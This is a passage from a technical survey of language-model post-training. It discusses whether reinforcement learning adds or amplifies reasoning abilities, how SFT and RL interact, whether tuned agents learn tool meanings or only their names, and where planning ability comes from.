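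Most of the evidence for this view comes from RL on mathematics and artificial puzzles. RL depends on the starting model more directly than SFT does, because it trains the model on its own attempts. Modern pipelines also use SFT in large part to prepare a model for RL.

### Amplification or new ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL, giving both many attempts at each problem. The RL-trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the originals caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. If RL added abilities, the trained models should instead have solved problems that the originals couldn't solve even in hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its RL-trained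 version with 128 attempts per problem (pass@128). In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses don't explain this. When Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, they found at least one correct answer with sound reasoning for 24 of them. RL had apparently made the models reliable on problems they could already solve some of the time, but left them unable to solve a few that they had solved only rarely. Supervised training on a stronger model's written reasoning, by contrast, raised pass@k well above the base model's at every number of attempts, so demonstrations did extend what that model could solve.

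In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion about RL, using a task that no model could have seen in pretraining. They wrote 25 small functions that alter a string of characters, for example by removing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first used supervised tuning to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does, then used RL to train it on problems that nest two functions, such as func_15(func_16("abc")). During RL, the definitions were hidden and the model was rewarded only for the correct final string. The test problems used functions that did not appear in the RL problems.

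Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on problems with three nested functions, and from 1% to 15% on problems with four. RL on single functions left both near zero. With five nested functions, more attempts widened the RL-trained model's lead over its starting point, from 4 points on one attempt to about 25 points on 1,024.

Supervised tuning on the model's own correct solutions to the same two-function problems reached only 15% on new two-function problems, compared with 64% for RL. The skill that RL taught also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, but only in a model that had already learned the puzzle's basic operations. In that model, accuracy on three-number problems was 35% instead of 17%.

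Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no new abilities because they used problems that the base model could already solve given enough attempts, so the model had little need to learn anything else during RL. This is plausible, and *OMEGA* (2025) supports their point about single functions. In its mathematics experiments, RL on two separate skills raised accuracy on each to above 69% in many cases, but the models mostly failed on problems that required both.

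*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with their result. It used chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. When the SFT data included two-part chains, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without any chains in the SFT data, RL brought no improvement, although the model could solve the separate parts.

### Why a rare success matters so much

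The way RL updates a model suggests how these results could all be right. Most of these studies use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that has the model make a group of attempts at each problem and compares their rewards. Attempt $i$ gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average and $\sigma_r$ is the spread of rewards within the group. Training makes attempts with a positive weight more likely and those with a negative weight less likely. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

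Suppose a group has eight attempts. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success in the group is $1 - 0.99^8$, or about 7.7%, so the model can learn from roughly one such problem in 13. If another model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, the chance is about 0.008%, or one problem in 12,500. A run that went once through 2,000 such problems would probably produce no successes. Both models would score near zero on an ordinary benchmark with one attempt per question.

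A problem that the model always solves is just as uninformative, because all eight rewards are again equal. For this reason, *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) treats difficulty as relative to the base model and identifies the useful problems as those the model solves on some attempts but not all.

### Two measures of a base model

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes two measurements to take before post-training, to predict what RL can do from there. One is solution support, the extent to which the model can produce complete correct solutions within a feasible number of attempts. The other is the state of the component skills, meaning whether the model can carry out each step of a solution on its own. (Qu calls them "full-solution support" and "atomic primitive coverage".) For a problem $x$,

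$$\hat{p}(x) = \text{pass@}K(x), \qquad \hat{c}(x) = \min_j q_j(x)$$

Here $K$ is the largest number of attempts the tester can run, and $q_j$ is how often the model gets step $j$ right when it has everything the step needs and is told explicitly what to do. The formula uses the minimum because one unreliable step is enough to spoil a solution.

In the calendar task, a tester would give the model Thursday's calendar and ask for a free half-hour, then separately give it Priya's address and a time and ask for the invitation call. A model might do both perfectly and still never book a meeting on its own. In that case, Qu suggests supplying the first few steps of a correct solution and seeing whether the model can finish. If it can, but can't do the whole task from the start, its problem is probably in choosing and linking the steps.

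The two measurements give three regimes:

| Regime | Complete solutions | Component skills | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | within reach | present | RL, mostly by raising pass@1 |
| Composition-limited | rare or never seen | present | RL if some attempts succeed; otherwise examples of complete solutions, easier problems first, or rewards for partial progress |
| Acquisition-limited | rare or never seen | at least one missing | mid-training, SFT or a stronger model's demonstrations, before or alongside RL |

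A model might also solve whole problems while failing on their supposed components. In that case, the tester has probably divided the task wrongly, or the model has memorised answers or found a shortcut.

On this account, Yue and colleagues mostly observed amplification, while Yuan and colleagues worked in the composition-limited regime, and their model had just enough early successes for RL to build on. It already solved about 5% of the three-function problems before RL, so it could presumably solve some of the two-function training problems too. The boundaries between regimes shift with the number of attempts that RL makes, and Qu has no rule yet for where to draw them.

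### Every component mastered and still no progress

Qu tested the idea on three small models using two operations on strings of five digits. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, wrapping round to zero after nine. F turns 58213 into 82135, and G then turns that into 12135. Each test problem is a sequence of two to four operations that includes both F and G.

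Each model went through several versions of supervised training. These covered either F alone or both operations separately, and some then added 100 or 300 examples of mixed sequences. All the checkpoints then went through the same RL, which gave a reward only if every step was correct. The table gives pass@1 in per cent on 150 new problems, before and after RL.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
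|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 100 sequences | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 300 sequences | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 sequences | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 sequences | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

After training on F and G separately, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any test problem in 64 attempts. RL then did not improve the two Qwen models. With 100 example sequences, both solved a few per cent of the problems, and RL then raised their scores to 45% and 31%.

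Gemma improved without any example sequences, which makes it look like an exception, but RL still had some successes to reinforce. According to the training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 RL training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those only once, that is about one success in 21,000 attempts. This supports the emphasis on rare successes, but it also shows a practical weakness of the measure, since 64 attempts at each of 150 test problems had not detected any.

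The component measure did worse. The models trained on F and then 300 sequences scored close to zero on G alone, yet they used G correctly in some complete solutions and improved under RL. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that component skills predict anything that solution support doesn't. Practising the components does seem to help, though, since a hundred sequences were enough for a model that had already learned G but achieved nothing for one that hadn't.

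### A controlled study of all the stages

The string experiments start from commercial models whose pretraining data only the companies know. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) instead pretrained their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic problems. They could vary the number of operations in a problem and its setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They counted a solution as correct only if every intermediate step was right.

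In the main experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. RL then raised pass@1 on problems in this range but never pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues had found. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42%, both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Zhang and colleagues call the 11-to-14 range the model's "edge of competence". They recommend choosing RL problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves in several, and updating the selection as the model improves.

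They also tested how much pretraining a new setting needs. The models were pretrained on problems of every length in one setting, but only on two-operation problems in another. When the second setting was absent from pretraining or made up only 0.1% of it, RL could not transfer the longer reasoning to that setting. At 1% it could, even for problems with 20 operations. That 1% could still be tens of millions of tokens, since pretraining used 10 billion. The 1% result may also be specific to these tiny models, which had no other text from which to learn about the second setting.

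Finally, they divided a fixed amount of computation between RL and mid-training on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar problems. Spending 80% on mid-training gave the highest pass@1 on problems like those used in training, but the hardest unfamiliar problems needed more RL. The study had no separate SFT stage, and its mid-training used worked solutions to the same kind of problem as the RL. The result therefore supports preparing a model for RL but doesn't show whether that preparation has to come before instruction tuning.

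Developers can even start RL during pretraining. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model score three kinds of continuation for each passage: the original text, a rewritten version and the new model's own attempts. The new model's attempts are poor at first, so it learns from the other two kinds until its own start to score higher. This gives RL successes to reinforce from the start. Continued pretraining of a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with this method improved factuality by a relative 36.2% and safety by a relative 18.5%.

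### When a better SFT score leads to a worse final model

If RL builds on rare successes, the best model to start from may not be the one that scores highest before RL. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) tested this on hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained with SFT and then RL on mathematics. For one Llama-3 model, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL. Higher SFT scores usually went with higher final scores, but the exceptions followed a pattern.

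Training a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model on the same SFT data eight times instead of twice raised its score after SFT but lowered its score after RL. Training on the shortest solutions also raised the SFT score quickly and lowered the score after RL, probably because such solutions are close to what the model would have written anyway. With Qwen3-4B-Base, SFT substantially improved the score before RL, but the score after RL fell as the number of passes over the data increased.

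A model with a higher score can be a worse starting point for RL. Suppose model A always solves the same 40% of problems and never solves the rest, while model B has a 30% chance on each attempt at 80% of the problems. A has the higher pass@1, at 40% against 24%, but RL gets no signal from A on any problem, whereas it could in principle raise B to 80%.

Kang and colleagues found that pass@64 after SFT predicted the final result much better than pass@1. Across different SFT datasets, its rank correlation was 0.94 for Llama and 0.98 for Mistral, compared with about 0.7 for pass@1. When they varied only the amount of data and the number of passes over it, the loss on held-out examples was also a good predictor. It rose as a model began to overfit, even while the benchmark score was still improving.

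### A theory of few hard examples and broad pretraining

*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, ICML 2026) offers a mathematical account of why the training stages need different data. In it, a model receives pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ with $y_i = \langle w, x_i \rangle$ and has to work out the hidden weights $w$. The inputs vary along many directions, which can be thought of as topics. Pretraining covers some directions well and others poorly, and the new task relies on the poorly covered ones.

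In their version of SFT, the model learns from every intermediate estimate of $w$. Solving the equations shows that the model fits the SFT examples in the directions they touch and keeps what pretraining gave it in all the others. The best examples therefore lie only in the directions that pretraining neglected. These examples are "hard" for the pretrained model because it makes its largest errors in those directions. Examples that also touch directions pretraining covered well replace good estimates with worse ones, and a larger dataset can do more of this damage.

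The case for small datasets is weaker than that summary suggests. The error peaks when the number of examples equals the number of directions they cover, a familiar effect in linear regression, then falls as the dataset grows. After that fall, the error remains higher than with a smaller dataset only if the spillover does enough harm.

To represent RL, Javanmard and colleagues train on the final estimate alone, after $k$ steps of reasoning. In a single direction, ignoring signs, the error after $k$ steps is roughly

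$$e_k = \left(\frac{\delta}{\gamma}\right)^k e_0$$

where $\gamma$ is how much pretraining covered that direction and $\delta$ is how much the new task adds to it. If pretraining covered it twice as much as the task adds, eight steps shrink the error to 0.4% of its original size. If it covered it half as much, the error grows 256-fold and training becomes unstable. Pretraining should therefore cover many directions evenly, because any neglected one can become a direction in which errors explode.

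This leads to the same advice as Qu's work, to use RL on tasks the model has partly learned, but for a different reason. The theory doesn't model the sampling of attempts. In the theory, an unfamiliar task makes the updates too large, whereas in the string experiments there was no update at all, so it can't explain those failures. Its experimental support comes from the same regression problem, including tests with a 9.5-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

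The argument for small SFT sets also applies only partly to agents. Shemla and colleagues' tuned models lost general knowledge, which looks like the interference the theory describes, but OpenThoughts-Agent was still improving at 100,000 trajectories.

### From puzzles to agents

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tests this question on tool use. It extends pass@k by also varying how many rounds of tool interaction each attempt is allowed. Among tasks that required combining several tool calls, RL enlarged the set the agent could solve, which it had not done in Yue and colleagues' mathematics results. Most of the improvement was in reasoning about what the tools returned, and little was in retrieving the information. Yue and colleagues had suggested that interaction over many turns might give RL the new experience it lacks in mathematics.

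Some earlier agent results fit the view that RL needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. In OpenThoughts-Agent, RL helped little until the model had been trained on demonstrations. AgentFounder's mid-training raised pass@3 by more than pass@1, as would be expected if it widened the range of solutions the model could produce. Neither project was designed to test this view, and both results could have other explanations.

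*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that models transferred what they learned from combined tasks to single skills better than from single skills to combined tasks. It therefore recommends training agents with RL on complete multi-step tasks with checkable results rather than on drills in individual tool calls. This recommendation agrees with the string experiments as long as the model completes some of those tasks. If it completes none, the developer has to supply demonstrations or easier tasks first.

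The specific numbers are unlikely to transfer to agents. An arithmetic problem has a known list of steps, but an agent can repair a program in many different ways, so a tester who splits the job into components may choose some that the agent never needs. RL runs at large companies can also make far more attempts than these experiments did, so they can find rarer successes.

Solution support is also harder to measure for agents. Sampling 64 attempts is practical for a mathematics problem but may not be for a task that takes a hundred tool calls per attempt. A plain base model with every skill the task requires could also have zero solution support just because the harness rejects the format of its calls.

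## Do tuned agents learn what tools do, or only how to call them?

A base model can fail a benchmark because it doesn't know the format the harness accepts, and a tuned agent can succeed partly because it knows that format. After trajectory tuning, an agent in a simulated shop may have learned what searching and clicking achieve, or only that the string "click" tends to follow the string "search". The score would be the same in either case as long as the test uses the same names as the training data, so the way to tell the two cases apart is to change the names.

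### Renaming the actions

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, tested this by renaming the actions available to agents, a method they call PIPE. They used 16 environments from AgentBench and AgentGym, two collections of agent tasks that include household chores in a text simulator, online shopping, database queries and word games. Agents tuned on trajectories from one collection attempted only that collection's environments. In each environment, an agent worked with three sets of action names in turn: the originals, synonyms ("take" becomes "grab") and meaningless symbols ("take" becomes "z2"). The prompt listed the current names and described what each action does. The tasks and the effects of the actions stayed the same, because a layer of software translated each new name back for the environment. This layer also rejected the old names with an error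 message, so an agent couldn't fall back on them.

If $s_0$ is the score with the original names, $s_1$ the score with synonyms and $s_2$ the score with symbols, the gap is

$$\Delta = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{2} - s_0$$

A value near zero means that the agent coped with the new names, and a large negative value means that it depended on the old ones. These are the results for Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld, the household simulator, where tuning used AgentGym's own trajectories:

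| Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before trajectory tuning | 50.5 | 49 | 45 | −3.5 |
| After trajectory tuning | 55 | 44 | 36 | −15 |

On an ordinary benchmark, tuning raised this model's score by 4.5 points, or nine of the 200 tasks. When the actions had new names, the tuned model scored lower than the untuned one, by 5 points with synonyms and 9 with symbols. Its gain depended on the old names, and tuning had also made it worse at working from the list of actions in its prompt.

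The transcripts show how this happens. One tuned agent, told to move with "navigate to", wrote "go to desk 1". The environment returned a message that "go to" was invalid and that the agent should use "navigate to", but the agent then wrote "go to drawer 1". A tuned Gemma3-4B made 5.5 such calls per ALFWorld task when commands were replaced with synonyms, while the untuned models made almost none. The tuned Qwen3-14B made only about 0.3 per task, which is probably too few to explain its whole drop in performance.

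The most extreme case is an older one, AgentLM-14B, a Llama 2 model from AgentTuning. It scored 61.2 on AgentBench's version of WebShop, a simulated online shop, but 4.4 when the actions "search" and "click" became "query" and "select", and 3.1 when they became symbols. GPT-3.5, which had no such tuning, scored 46 with the original names, 56.4 with the new words and 50.5 with symbols.

Renaming tools also lowers the scores of untuned models, though. GPT-5-mini fell from 36.2 to 1.3 in the same shop when symbols replaced the names. *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced function names with numbered labels, and scores fell on all its datasets, severely on two. Names carry information even for a model that reads the descriptions, so the informative comparison is between a tuned and an untuned model under the same names.

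### How much of the gain survives

The table shows that comparison for two models. Each figure is the score after tuning minus the score before tuning, with the same action names both times.

| Model and environment | Number of actions | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, ALFWorld | 13 | +4.5 | −5.0 | −9.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, SciWorld (simulated laboratory) | 26 | +26.6 | +14.3 | +4.2 |
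| Qwen3-14B, WebShop | 2 | +79.3 | +74.6 | +72.1 |
| Gemma3-4B, ALFWorld | 13 | +23.0 | +3.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma3-4B, SciWorld | 26 | +33.9 | +11.1 | +9.5 |
| Gemma3-4B, WebShop | 2 | +57.4 | +39.0 | +58.9 |

Gu and colleagues call this partial transfer, and conclude that trajectory tuning teaches some of what the tools mean along with some shortcuts. The mixture evidently varies a great deal, since most of the gain survives on WebShop, almost none survives on ALFWorld, and SciWorld is in between. Even the gain that survives may not all come from understanding the tools, because PIPE changes only the names in the interface. Qwen3-14B is a capable model, and it probably scored only 9.6 on WebShop before tuning because it didn't know how to operate there. Some of the 70-odd points it kept could come from habits that a different layout would break.

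There were exceptions. Renaming hardly affected tuned models in the SQL environment, and in a crafting game they lost little more than untuned ones. Agent-FLAN, designed to separate format from reasoning, often lost less than AgentLM, but its shop score still fell from 46.1 to 13.6 and then to 0, and it scored 0 on ALFWorld even with the original names. A small drop after renaming can also hide a loss from tuning itself. With the original names, Qwen3-14B solved all 25 maze tasks and all 25 word-guessing tasks before tuning, but only eight of each afterward.

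Gu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how many actions a model must learn and how many examples it gets. SciWorld has 26 actions and 2,120 training trajectories, whereas AgentGym's WebShop has two actions and 3,930 trajectories. They argue that when there are many actions and few examples of each, a model memorises strings because that is easier than learning what each action does.

This fits AgentGym's results better than AgentBench's. AgentBench's shop also has only two actions, with 351 trajectories, yet the AgentLM models collapsed there. They lost less than nine points on average in its knowledge-graph environment, which has seven actions and slightly fewer trajectories. The number of examples may well matter, since AgentGym's shop has eleven times as many trajectories and the agents trained on it held up much better. But those agents were Qwen3 and Gemma3 models instead of Llama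 2, which could also explain the difference.

### When both names are available

A falling score doesn't show whether an agent prefers the old names or simply can't manage without them. Gu and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which the prompt offers each action under both its original name and a synonym, and either one works. In task $k$, the agent uses original names $a_k$ times and synonyms $b_k$ times. Interface Reliance is

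$$\text{IR} = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{a_k+\alpha}{b_k+\alpha}\right)^{1/K}$$

where $K$ is the number of tasks and $\alpha$, normally 1, prevents division by zero. A value of 1 means no preference, and 3 means that the agent typically uses the old name about three times as often. This kind of average, the geometric mean, keeps one long task from dominating. Suppose an agent uses the old name 20 times and the new one never in one task, then the new name once and the old one never in another. The ratios are 21 and 0.5. Their ordinary average is 10.75, while the formula gives about 3.2. Gu and colleagues also run everything twice, with each kind of name listed first in turn, and average the counts.

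On SciWorld, tuning raised IR from 0.8 to 3.9 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.9 to 7.7 for Gemma3-4B. The highest IR in the main results is 15.5, for AgentLM on AgentBench's version of ALFWorld. That test renames the labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION" that introduce each part of a reply, not the household actions, so this value measures how much AgentLM depends on the reply format.

The two measures often disagree. AgentLM's IR in the shop was 1.00, although its score collapsed when the old names were removed. Qwen3-14B's IR on ALFWorld was only 1.13. One possible reason is that an agent that always copies the first name in the prompt also gets an IR of 1 when the two runs are averaged. An IR well above 1 is therefore good evidence of a shortcut, but an IR of 1 doesn't show that an agent can handle a new interface. Renaming the actions and rerunning the benchmark is a better test of that.

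### Names a model already expects

Even before tuning on trajectories, models are more likely to produce some tool names than others. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) noticed that small models often call plausible but nonexistent tools instead of the ones in the prompt. They suspected that the models were following naming patterns learned in pretraining, so they renamed the tools to suit the model and left its weights unchanged.

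Their method gives the model a description of a tool and asks for a name 32 times, with some randomness. Each candidate $s_i$ then gets a score for "peakedness", the number of other candidates that closely resemble it:

$$\phi(s_i) = \sum_{j \ne i} \mathbb{1}\left[d(s_i, s_j) \le 0.2\,\ell_{\max}\right]$$

Here $d$ counts the single-character edits needed to turn one name into the other, and $\ell_{\max}$ is the length of the longest candidate. When the longest candidate has 20 characters, names up to four edits apart count as similar. The candidate with the highest score becomes the tool's name, and a lookup table translates it back to the original name when the model makes a call.

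Renaming cut calls to plausible but non-existent tools by 80%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 88.3% on requests that need several tools, and from 58.1% to 68.6% on RoTBench, a separate test of tool selection. Renaming beat fine-tuning on some tasks, and it often improved fine-tuned models further. Accuracy sometimes fell slightly, such as from 75.1% to 72.6% for Qwen2.5-3B on requests that need several tools.

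The link to pretraining is an inference. Peakedness does track familiarity, since Lee and colleagues showed that it rises as a model trains on a set of schemas, but a finished model could have picked up its naming habits at any stage of training. Names chosen by two human annotators also worked about as well for Llama-3.1-8B as the model's preferred names, which suggests that some of the original names were poor. Still, if a model does better when a tool has the name it would have chosen, it is not relying on the description alone. Trajectory tuning seems to replace one set of expected names with another and to make the model stick to them more rigidly.

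Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* that descriptions affect how well agents use tools. One of their examples is a tool that "fetches the year a particular scientific work was published". Asked about Newton's law of gravitation, an agent passed in "Law of Universal Gravitation", which is not the title of a published work. When the description asked for the full title, the agent supplied *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica* and got the answer.

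They trained a model to write such descriptions for tools it has never seen. Early training examples included records of what went wrong when an agent used each tool. Later examples increasingly left these records out, so the model had to predict the problems from the schema. On requests that need several steps, the new descriptions raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 33.5% to 44.6%. Descriptions rewritten to follow ordinary documentation guidelines reached 41.5%, so most of the improvement came from good documentation practice. The learned rewriting also helped when the agent had more than 150 tools to choose from, and it added to the gains from fine-tuning the agent.

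### Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

Gu and colleagues studied only supervised tuning. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) state their thesis in their title, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and changed a rule in each at test time. In a card game where the model combines four cards to make 24, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model chose compass directions such as "north" in training and relative ones such as "left" in the test.

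SFT and RL started from the same checkpoint and used the same amount of computation. In the text version of the navigation task, that checkpoint chose the right step 80.8% of the time under the new rule. Further SFT lowered this to 1.3%, and RL raised it to 91.8%. In the text version of the card game, SFT lowered accuracy from 11.5% to 3.4%, and RL raised it to 15.0%.

The slogan leaves out that both methods started from a checkpoint that had already had some SFT. When Chu and colleagues tried RL on the card game without it, every run failed because the model's answers were too disorganised to score. When they started from a checkpoint with too much SFT, RL couldn't restore performance under the new rule. Their experiment therefore compares more SFT with RL after a little initial SFT. They also trained the model on only one rule, so it could fit the training data without using the rule in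 the prompt.

### Narrow prompts

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, blame that last feature. They used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT with the moves named "up", "down", "left" and "right", their models solved almost every ordinary Sokoban puzzle but none in which the prompt renamed the moves.

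They then built a "fake" environment, where the prompt specifies numbers but only the original words work. Qwen2.5-7B solved 93% of these puzzles. It could still play well but had stopped using the part of the prompt that never changed in training. To fix this, they gave the four moves random names in every training example and stated their meanings in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved by Qwen2.5-7B. Neither the renamed versions nor puzzles with two boxes appeared in training.

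| Training | Original names | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only, fixed names | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Moves only, random names | 91 | 92 | 89 | 84 | 33 |
| Moves with reasoning, fixed names | 100 | 73 | 80 | 22 | 57 |
| Moves with reasoning, random names | 100 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 58 |
| A little SFT, then RL | 90 | 76 | 69 | 55 | 36 |

Random names solved the naming problem but didn't make the model better at harder puzzles, where most of the improvement came from written-out reasoning. So an agent can become robust to a new interface without getting better at the task, or the reverse.

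The result shows that plain SFT can produce a model that follows new instructions. It is weaker evidence that SFT beats RL. The second model, a Llama, solved only 43% of the ordinary puzzles after RL, so the RL baseline may have been poor. The reasoning in the demonstrations also came from a Qwen3-8B that had already been trained with RL on these tasks.

### Data diversity and training length

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that the usual comparison between RL and SFT is uneven, because RL typically makes eight attempts at each problem while SFT gets one correct solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning, where RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT did worse than RL when trained on one solution per problem. It did nearly as well with about 39,000 correct solutions, the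 number RL had produced, and matched RL with 138,000 attempts, most of them wrong. SFT did better than RL when 90% of the attempts came from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B.

Hou and colleagues think the larger datasets helped because they included more of the rare ways to solve a problem. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that read images, also focuses on the data and proposes filtering the SFT examples to close the gap. But Hou and colleagues' best SFT model learned mostly from the attempts of an RL-trained model so, as in the Sokoban experiment, SFT copied behaviour that RL had already found. Their results are good evidence that the SFT objective doesn't force a model to memorise, but much weaker evidence that a developer could do without RL.

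A third reply is that a short training run could give the impression that SFT doesn't generalise. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tuned base models on 20,480 long mathematical solutions and tracked their scores in other subjects. The scores often fell at first, then recovered and finally passed their starting level. Qwen3-14B-Base started at 44.1% on graduate-level science questions. It scored 46.8% after one pass over all the solutions, and 59.9% after the same number of training steps spent on eight passes over an eighth of them. Weaker base models gained little or got worse.

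*EvoLM* (2025) found the opposite in a 1-billion-parameter model, whose performance on unfamiliar tasks peaked after two to four passes and then declined. The model's size may explain the conflict, given what Ren and colleagues found with weaker models. Gu and colleagues' training runs are more relevant to agents. Over eight passes, Qwen3-8B's score on database tasks with renamed actions fell and then recovered, much as Ren and colleagues would predict. It recovered less on operating-system tasks, and on SciWorld the gap remained after the last pass. Longer training can help, but it doesn't reliably remove a shortcut.

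### Which remedies have evidence

Varying the names has the best controlled evidence, because in Sokoban that change alone raised success from zero to between 84% and 92%. Others have applied the idea to tools. *AdaReasoner* (2026) randomises tool and argument names during training and rewords the descriptions, so that a model working with images has to choose tools by meaning. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) trains agents to behave consistently when the same task comes with different interfaces. When neutral labels replaced the tool names in its RoTBench test with Qwen2.5-3B, this method tied for the best accuracy with training on several interfaces alone. Neutral labels helped most where the test had scrambled the names, presumably because misleading names reduce accuracy more than meaningless ones do.

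A new harness is a bigger change than new tool names, because it can alter the format of calls, the layout of results and what the agent sees of its own history. *Orchard* (2026) trained models on software-repair trajectories, each from one of two harnesses. The models fixed 53.5% to 57.9% of the bugs in the harness they had trained with and 19.0% to 28.0% in the other. RL alone doesn't prevent this, because a model trained in one fixed harness also learns to solve tasks under that harness's conventions, according to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026). KAT-Coder's developers therefore use several harnesses with different call formats.

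Training in several harnesses has support from realistic tasks, including the mid-training that improved Nemotron mainly in harnesses other than its usual one. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) tested it with SFT followed by RL, using the same tasks and recipe for two versions of a Qwen3 model:

| Training | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| In ZeroClaw only | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
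| In all three harnesses | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

Training in one harness carried over a little to the other two. Training in all three worked better, even in ZeroClaw, the original harness. But the second model was tested only in harnesses it had trained in, so its large gain in Codex doesn't show that it would cope with a fourth. *Harness-S* (2026) did test harnesses that were absent from training. Its agents, trained by RL with help from variants of one harness, still outscored other trained agents in Claude Code and OpenClaw, but they scored lower there than in the harness used in training.

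The idea of training on more examples per tool has the weakest support. Gu and colleagues suggest splitting complicated trajectories into simpler ones that each focus on a single tool, but they inferred this from differences between environments and didn't train a model that way. Training on single-tool trajectories could also leave a model unable to chain calls, as happened with Toolformer.

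## Where does the ability to plan come from?

The Sokoban experiments showed that an agent can know its interface well and still plan badly, so the two skills may come from different parts of its training.

Researchers use "planning" to mean several different things. Latent planning happens inside the network as the model writes. It chooses a later word and picks earlier words to fit, as when it writes "an" in the calendar task because "invitation" is coming. A written plan is a complete list of steps, such as a series of moves or a travel itinerary, that the model produces before anyone carries it out. In the calendar task, the list might begin with checking Thursday's meetings. Multi-step action is what an agent does in a live task, where each result can change the next step, as when it tries Friday after finding Thursday full. Most of the controlled experiments concern latent planning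 or written plans, but agents need multi-step action more.

### A later word that shapes earlier ones

The best-known example of latent planning comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that a representation of "rabbit" was active before the model began the line. When they suppressed it, the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

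Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned this idea into two tests that apply to any text. They used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable word or idea. Suppose the model is about to write token $y_n$ and will later write $y_m$. A feature passes the test of future-token encoding if its direction $w_f$, translated into scores for the vocabulary, puts $y_m$ near the top. For the test of precursor influence, the researchers subtract the feature from the model's internal state $h$ at an early position,

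$$h' = h - \alpha w_f$$

and let the model continue. The next token must change, at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$ must change, and $y_m$ must disappear from the output. A feature that passes both tests counts as planning. If suppressing a feature matters only just before $y_m$, the model was improvising.

In one programming task, a model had to write Python code that sorts a list of pairs by their second element. The code can do this with the list's name, a comma, and a sort key that contains the number 1. A feature for "1" was already active before the model wrote the comma. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, so the "1" never appeared and the program failed.

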